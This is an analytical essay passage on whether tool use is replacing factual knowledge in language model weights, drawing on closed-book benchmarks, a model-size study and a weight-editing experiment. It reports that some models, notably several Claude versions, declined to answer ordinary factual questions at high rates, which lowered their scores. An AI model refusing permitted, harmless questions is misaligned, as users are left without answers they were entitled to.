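Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It has factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The highest share of correct answers the company reported in early 2026 was 56 percent, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By spring it had reported 57 percent for GPT-5.5, and by September its best listed score was 67 percent, by Claude Fable 5.1. The same model scored 68 percent on the company's October version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but that version leaves out questions that had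 become too easy, so the two scores aren't comparable.

The best model's score rose 11 points in well under a year, so developers don't seem to be moving facts out of the weights. However, this compares only the best model at each time, and other models may not have improved.

### Knowing less or saying less

Closed-book scores also depend on how readily a model guesses. Epoch AI ran *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, with only the question as a prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent of the time. A cautious model's score can therefore greatly understate its knowledge. This may partly explain why Co-LMLM outscored Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark.

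In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carried no penalty, and retired its older scores. The models it retested had declined to answer 15 percent of questions on average, which fell to under 1 percent after the change. Trends that mix scores from before and after such a change can't be used as evidence about *d*.

### Facts and model size

A better test is whether models of the same size know less than they used to. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li chose questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as what year a particular museum opened.

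Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the score rose steadily with size:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

Here *A* is the share of correct answers, *N* is the number of weights and α is 0.159. Increasing the number of weights tenfold therefore adds about 16 percentage points to *A*, and gaining 10 points takes about 4.3 times as many weights (10<sup>10/15.9</sup>).

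The number of weights needed for a given level of skill halves about every three and a half months, according to an estimate known as the densing law. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, scores at a fixed model size would have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of only 1.6 points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

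This result is relevant to displacement, though Li doesn't discuss the connection, because tool use became common over the same period. If developers had been removing facts from the weights to make room for other abilities, a model of a given size should contain fewer facts in 2026 than in 2023, and on average it doesn't. That counts against any large change in how much a model of a given size contains, but it doesn't settle the matter. If tools hadn't existed, developers might have added more facts, for instance by training for longer. They might also have responded to tools by choosing smaller models.

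Li also tested commercial models, whose sizes are secret:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 68–72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% |

The four releases after GPT-5 come closest here to showing tools replacing knowledge in the weights, because their scores on facts fell, but GPT-5.5 then scored higher than any of them. The later Claude models' scores probably fell because the models became more cautious. They refused to answer far more often, and Li counted each refusal as zero. The newer Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5 percent.

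On this evidence, *d* for factual knowledge in the leading models is probably well below two thirds and may be close to zero. There is no comparable evidence for other abilities. But Davidson and colleagues estimated that tools can cost far less than training that achieves the same gain, so developers can use tools to make gains they would never have paid for through training. This also suggests a low *d*, at least in the short term. Over ten years *d* might be higher, because larger models might eventually have learned the same things anyway.

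### The cognitive core

Some people in the field would like to replace much more of the knowledge in the weights. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Patel that training on internet text does two unrelated things: it gives the model a great deal of knowledge, and it develops general methods for solving problems. His idea of a cognitive core is to keep the methods and remove some of the knowledge, which he suspects holds models back. He thinks agents do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet, perhaps because they rely too heavily on what they remember.

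Others focus on cost. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke asks why a model sorting someone's email should compute with weights that store the order of the kings of England. A short summary from a search would be much cheaper on the rare occasions when the model needs that fact. A model without such facts might be small enough to run on a phone all day at almost no cost. Goedecke notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a similar model as one of the company's goals.

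Li's results make this plan look attractive. If developers can keep fitting the same skills into fewer weights but can't do this with facts, facts will take up a growing share of any small model. LMLMs have learned to look up many facts, though only at a small scale so far. A lookup model also has to recognise when it doesn't know something, and even very small models can learn to decline to answer. MiniCPM5-1B gave a wrong answer to only 1 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, the lowest rate in the September list from Artificial Analysis.

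Neither motive is about safety, and this affects which facts developers would move out of the weights. A developer who wants a cheap model will move out whatever people rarely ask about. This may remove some hazardous knowledge by accident, but the model's search tool would bring back anything public. People can also copy a model that fits on a phone and run it without supervision, and nobody could then control which stores it reads.

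### Why developers keep facts in the weights

Looking up a fact, even in a local database, is slower than recalling it from the weights, and a live web search usually takes longer still. A person who asks for a summary of a French novel doesn't want to wait while the model looks up what Normandy is.

Storing facts in a large model can also take less computation than Goedecke's example suggests. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of weights but use only a few for each token. With such a model, the email sorter would skip most of the weights, probably including many that hold facts about kings. Li found that these models' scores on factual questions tracked their total number of weights more closely than the number used for each token. A developer can therefore add facts by adding blocks, which takes more memory but little extra computation per token.

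A model also needs knowledge to search well. Suppose a gardener writes that her tomatoes have dark, sunken patches at the bottom. A model that knows about blossom end rot can search for it by name and find advice on watering. Without that knowledge, the model has to search for the description and may find pages about fungal disease, in which case it would give wrong advice and cite a real source for it.

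The most serious doubt is whether a model can reason well without facts stored in its weights. People learn general methods from particular examples, and Goedecke suspects that models do too, so removing the examples might weaken the methods. Larger models also seem to form broader concepts, such as "animal" where a small model has only "dog", and good reasoning may depend on these concepts.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested how far memorization and reasoning can be separated in a model with 7 billion weights. They divided the weights in three layers into components and measured how sharply the model's errors, averaged over a large amount of text, would rise if each component changed. Components score high if the model uses them for many kinds of text. The researchers removed the low-scoring ones, which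 matter for only a few passages.

| Task | Performance kept after the removal |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model kept almost all of its reasoning and reading ability, which is encouraging for Karpathy's idea. It lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78 percent, but it could still name most countries' largest cities. It also got worse at arithmetic, which no one would have predicted from a plan to remove facts. In one problem about sheep, it repeated every step of the original solution correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. A calculator would fix that particular error.

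The edited model kept at least 74 percent of its performance on questions answered from memory, so most of the facts were still in place. The experiment therefore can't show how well a model would reason with nearly all of them gone. Merullo and colleagues also edited a finished model, which had learned to reason with the help of those facts. A model that never had them might not have learned to reason as well.

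Companies also have a commercial reason to keep facts in the weights. Small models now do better than GPT-3.5, which people once thought would transform everyday life if it ran on a phone. Yet Goedecke observes that they remain mostly toys, because users can get much better results from large models online. As long as that is true, a company that removes facts from its main model risks losing customers to one that keeps the facts and adds the same tools.

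Tools are more likely to replace knowledge in the weights where training was never very practical. A company that wants a model to know its contracts could train a model on them, but it would have to retrain it whenever a contract changed, which retrieval avoids. Such cases may be common, but closed-book tests don't measure them because they cover public facts.
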